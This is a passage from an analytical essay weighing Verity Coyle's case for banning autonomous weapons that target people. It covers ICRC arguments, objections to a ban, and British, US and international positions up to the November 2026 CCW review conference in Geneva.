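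The argument starts from the user's duty to judge, before activating an autonomous weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. For strikes on people, that judgement can become wrong within seconds. Attackers must spare anyone who is surrendering, or who is defenceless through wounds or sickness, and the signs vary. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States, treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it.

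Whether a civilian is protected from attack can depend on their motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Someone who does it to help the enemy is taking part in the fighting and loses protection for as long as that lasts, but someone who does it for personal profit stays protected.

The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. This is probably the strongest support for Coyle's ban in wartime, because people who disagree about dignity can accept it. But the ICRC is making a judgement about risk, and does not claim that every such use would be unlawful.

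### Objections to the ban

One objection to a ban is that combatants are lawful targets. A soldier may kill an enemy soldier who is asleep or running away without considering that person's individual worth, so it is unclear why a machine should not. Article 36 replies that the law permits such attacks but does not require them, and that a human attacker can always choose not to fire. This is true, but mercy is not a legal duty, and Docherty accepts that the right to life does not require compassion. The ICRC's point about surrender is a better reply, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and stop being a lawful target. The objection does not apply to policing, where nobody is a lawful target merely for belonging to a group.

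Another objection is that machines might kill fewer civilians because they do not panic or take revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks. The ICRC replies that the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. That comparison is fairer, but it could still favour autonomous weapons, for example if soldiers who chose their targets wrongly killed ten civilians and soldiers who released autonomous weapons in similar operations wrongly killed four. The ICRC expects the opposite result, but in 2021 it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from mines, so there was no combat record to check.

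A stronger reply is that armies can have much of the accuracy without autonomy. The same software could warn a soldier that a target seems to be surrendering, or block the shot, while still leaving the soldier to choose whom to attack. This would not help when the enemy has jammed the link between weapon and operator, and the ICRC lists such jamming among the reasons militaries are interested in autonomy. In those conditions, supporters of the ban have to accept that an army may be unable to attack.

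The hardest objection is that being killed by a machine may not be a distinct wrong. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider the people in it as individuals either. Docherty relies on the late Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, who argued that a human must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. But someone also decides to activate an autonomous weapon, and may take that decision seriously. The remaining difference is that the gunner chooses a place and a time, while the autonomous weapon selects people because they fit a description.

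People can also choose targets by matching them to a pattern. In "signature strikes", drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without knowing who they were. Critics objected to killing people on this basis even though human operators were involved throughout. If digital dehumanisation is what makes autonomous weapons wrong, banning them would prevent only some of it.

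Anyone who would ban a more accurate machine on grounds of dignity alone must be willing to accept the deaths of civilians it would have spared. Those civilians would have good reason to prefer the machine. Docherty largely avoids this choice because she thinks it implausible that machines will ever be good enough for it to arise.

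## How Coyle's demand compares with British and other state positions, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a policy paper on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It opposed weapons that "operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". In April 2023 Coyle told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that this was "a step in the right direction". But she wanted the Government to require "control" rather than "involvement", and to treat the lack of meaningful human control as "a key defining feature of prohibited weapons systems".

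### "Involvement" and "control"

The long mission described earlier, in which a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for 24 hours and attacks anything that looks like an armoured vehicle, shows why the word might matter. Engineers choose the training data, lawyers review the design, a commander sets the area and the hours, and an officer reads the report afterwards. Read literally, that is human involvement throughout the lifecycle, but the mission fails Coyle's test because nobody knows which vehicles the weapon will strike or can judge any particular strike.

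The Government could answer, perhaps correctly, that such involvement is neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate". But under those terms, the ministry that buys and uses the weapon decides what qualifies.

Ministers have also used "control", the word Coyle prefers. UNA-UK's *UK Stop Killer Robots* analyses their answers to nine parliamentary questions from August and September 2022. In one, the Government said it wanted international norms that would secure "meaningful and context-appropriate levels of human control", and that people could exercise control by setting a system's operational parameters as well as by supervising it live. Coyle accepts much the same for missile defences, and the campaign agreed that limits on time, area and type of target can count as control. The campaign wanted to know how tight those limits would be. Whether a government uses the word "control" therefore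 matters less than Coyle's criticism implies.

The two sides were further apart on weapons that target people. The Bishop of Oxford asked ministers whether a human would supervise every decision to take a life, and whether they had assessed the ethics of using autonomous weapons against people. According to UNA-UK, ministers neither assured him that a human would supervise every such decision nor pointed to an assessment. The 2022 paper had said that human supervision could be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

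| Position | Human role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British Government, 2022 | "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | National policy, alongside opposition to a treaty |
| US Defense Department | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal requirement, reportedly removed in January 2026 |
| Draft rules discussed in Geneva, 2025 | "appropriate human judgement and control" | Proposed basis for a binding instrument |
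| Coyle, 2023 | "meaningful human control over the use of force" | Proposed treaty obligation, with a ban on weapons that cannot meet it |

Judgement is only one of the three requirements in Coyle's evidence. An operator could judge a situation correctly and still be unable to stop the weapon, which would satisfy the American wording but not hers. The draft rules come closest to her position, although "appropriate" is as open to interpretation there as in the other texts.

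### Britain's case against a treaty

In its 2022 answers the Government said that humanitarian law already provided a framework for regulation, and that a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems" and so would hinder legitimate research. UNA-UK replied, surely rightly, that negotiators would write the definitions. It also accused the Government of inconsistency for wanting new legislation on crewless ships to help innovation. That comparison is weaker, because a law that lets crewless ships operate removes an obstacle for their makers, while a weapons treaty would create one.

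In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee asked the Government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life and to adopt an operational definition of such weapons. The committee used Coyle's word, "control", and called for faster progress towards an effective international instrument, but it did not insist on a treaty, which was her main demand. In its reply the Government declined to adopt a definition, which fitted poorly with its complaint that a treaty would ban undefined systems.

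In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United Kingdom restated its view that humanitarian law applies to all military capabilities, with "no waivers or exemptions", and that autonomous weapons reveal no gap in it. The first point is correct, and Coyle did not dispute it. But a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not specify how long a weapon may search before the commander's original judgement is out of date. States can set that limit in national rules or in a treaty, and Britain preferred national rules.

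Labour took office in July 2024. In *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, a briefing for Article 36, Minor (2024) urged the government to break with its predecessor and support negotiations through the UN General Assembly. The government instead kept to the CCW talks in Geneva. When an MP asked in November 2025 whether it supported negotiating a treaty in 2027, the minister Stephen Doughty called the CCW "the appropriate forum" and described it as inclusive, expert and based on consensus (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2025).

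Two months earlier, 42 states had told the same forum that its draft rules were ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, as Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Since France, Germany and 12 other NATO members had joined, Britain could no longer attribute its caution to NATO membership.

British policy on a treaty had changed little by the autumn of 2026, when another new government was in office. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote that Britain had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. On 20 October the Foreign Office answered a question about how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), cites a UN resolution, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, and work with NATO.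 It mentions "practical risk-reduction measures" but not a treaty.

Coyle had told the Lords that Britain was reluctant because the Government wanted to be a technological leader and felt that regulation was in tension with this. She saw no conflict, because clear rules would tell companies what they could develop. She also credited Britain with being constructive at the Geneva talks and defending campaigners' access when other governments tried to exclude them.

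### The American requirement and "maximum lethality"

Coyle was more hopeful about US policy in 2023 than later events justified. She told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the United States usually prefers non-binding guidance, which falls short of what Amnesty wanted but can still be helpful. She said American policy was "moving in the right direction". Her view was reasonable at the time, because the Defense Department had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 and had updated its directive that January. In February the State Department had launched a voluntary international declaration on military AI.

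A January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in the opposite direction. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes it as a strategy for accelerating the Pentagon's use of AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The qualifier matters because a memo can shift priorities without formally repealing a directive.

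The Pentagon also fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch reports that the department then signed a deal with OpenAI that permits "any lawful use". What the law prohibits matters a great deal under such a contract, which strengthens the argument for legal rules over voluntary ones. But a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined.

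In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress that the military would soon have a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. He has advocated "maximum lethality" and disparaged what he called "stupid rules of engagement". Coyle, now speaking for Human Rights Watch, told Common Dreams that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection". Her claim depends on the word "sole", because a force that cared only about lethality would not judge whether an attack was proportionate.

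Her criticism would apply equally to an air force with only human pilots, so it does not by itself support rules on autonomy. But it is relevant to Lord Houghton's argument that rules of engagement would keep killer robots off the battlefield, because those rules offer little protection under a defence secretary who regards them as an obstacle.

### A treaty without the major powers

Lord Hamilton told Coyle that new international law had little point unless China, Russia, the United States and NATO members took part. Lord Sarfraz worried that Britain would fall behind if it restrained itself and its adversaries did not. The chair added that someone could assemble an autonomous weapon in a suburban shed, whereas making plutonium for a nuclear bomb takes heavy industry that inspectors can find.

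Coyle replied that no international norm is universally obeyed, but that the treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions had set benchmarks and stigmatised those who ignored them. She wanted to confine the worst systems to "a handful of wrong actors". A treaty could also provide for monitoring and information sharing, which would help curb unlawful development and transfers.

Cluster munitions provide some evidence for this, in addition to the American promise on landmines. The United States never joined the treaty banning them, yet their last American manufacturer, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Stigma seems to have affected the company even without the treaty, since it blamed a political climate in which it struggled to get exports approved.

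More recent evidence is worse for Coyle. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, and in 2024 it approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty. The stigma against these weapons appears to weaken when governments fear invasion, which is also when they would most want autonomous weapons. Coyle's 2026 statement that major powers "eventually abide by" such norms is therefore too strong. The record better supports her more modest claim to the Lords that these treaties changed behaviour without universal membership.

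Violations would also be harder to stigmatise with autonomous weapons than with landmines, because outsiders could not detect them. Anyone who finds a mine can see that somebody has used one, but a drone such as the Kargu-2 looks the same whether an operator or its software selects the target. Treaty members could require manufacturers to keep records or forbid them to build in target profiles of people, though a software update could add such profiles later. Coyle mentioned monitoring but did not tell the peers how it would work.

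Blanchard gave a different answer to the fear of falling behind. He saw no military advantage in a weapon that cannot tell combatants from civilians. That argument applies to the crudest systems, but not to one that finds enemy soldiers efficiently and sometimes kills civilians. An unscrupulous army might find such a weapon very useful.

### The draft rules of September 2026

In September 2026, the CCW's expert group met for the last time before the review conference. Its draft rules were close to Coyle's idea of control. Bonnie Docherty summarised them in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September. A responsible chain of command would oversee each weapon, and users would limit its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. Only a human could change its target or mission parameters,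 and people would have to be able to deactivate it. Coyle had raised most of these points with the Lords three years earlier.

The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, the prohibition Coyle had called most important in relation to the British position. Docherty asked for this ban but said it could wait for negotiations. This was a sensible tactic if the aim was to get talks started, but it postponed the most contested demand. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for both of the bans Coyle supports, on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

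The group then adopted a weaker text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls its report "heavily watered-down" and says both countries had weakened it. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concedes that the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

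On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, over three sessions, to produce a draft protocol that year. France and Germany joined the call but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority of states still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, Løvold reports, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark text that delegations have not agreed on. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

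On the last night, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They accepted "an instrument" instead of a protocol, which left open whether it would be legally binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" this instrument and to include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

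ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 2028 as the target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

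This is progress from 2021, when the parties agreed only to spend ten days considering proposals. They now have a document to produce and a deadline for it. But the document need not be binding, and any one party can still block it.

Accounts differ on how far the United States was to blame. Løvold holds it responsible alongside Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The two accounts are compatible, since a country can work hard for an agreement while making sure it is weak.

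The same Guardian report listed Britain among the countries that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also listed France and Germany, which is hard to reconcile with their support for Ireland's proposal a month earlier. They may have backed away from that position to seek consensus, or the report may have merged different positions. The description of Britain fits everything its governments had said since 2022.

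### Coyle's expectations of 2023

Coyle told the Lords it was "just a matter of time" before Britain came round. She based this on the Arms Trade Treaty, which Britain had not supported at first but later championed. She gave no date, so her prediction cannot strictly be disproved, but the comparison is not encouraging. In 2006, about three years after campaigners launched Control Arms, Britain co-authored the General Assembly resolution that began work on the treaty. It was still resisting on autonomous weapons after 13 years of talks. Britain also had its own export controls when it backed the treaty, so the treaty required less of it than limits on weapons it might want to use would.

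Coyle judged the CCW itself more accurately. Lord Hamilton asked whether new law would have to wait for Russia to lift its veto. She said it would not, because states could move to another forum. She also warned that Russia was not the only obstacle, because its objections had allowed other governments to keep quiet about their own reluctance. The American and British positions in November 2026 fit that description well.

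States can also call negotiations without a consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the convention a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to all states. Bot Mutiny reports that the Red Cross had counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. If at least 65 of those are parties and would vote for a conference, there are already enough votes to call one.

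A conference of that kind would address Coyle's complaint that the CCW excludes countries these weapons will affect, but it could not make Britain take part. In early 2023 Coyle attended a meeting in Costa Rica where Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding instrument. She told the Lords that Britain had been invited but did not attend.
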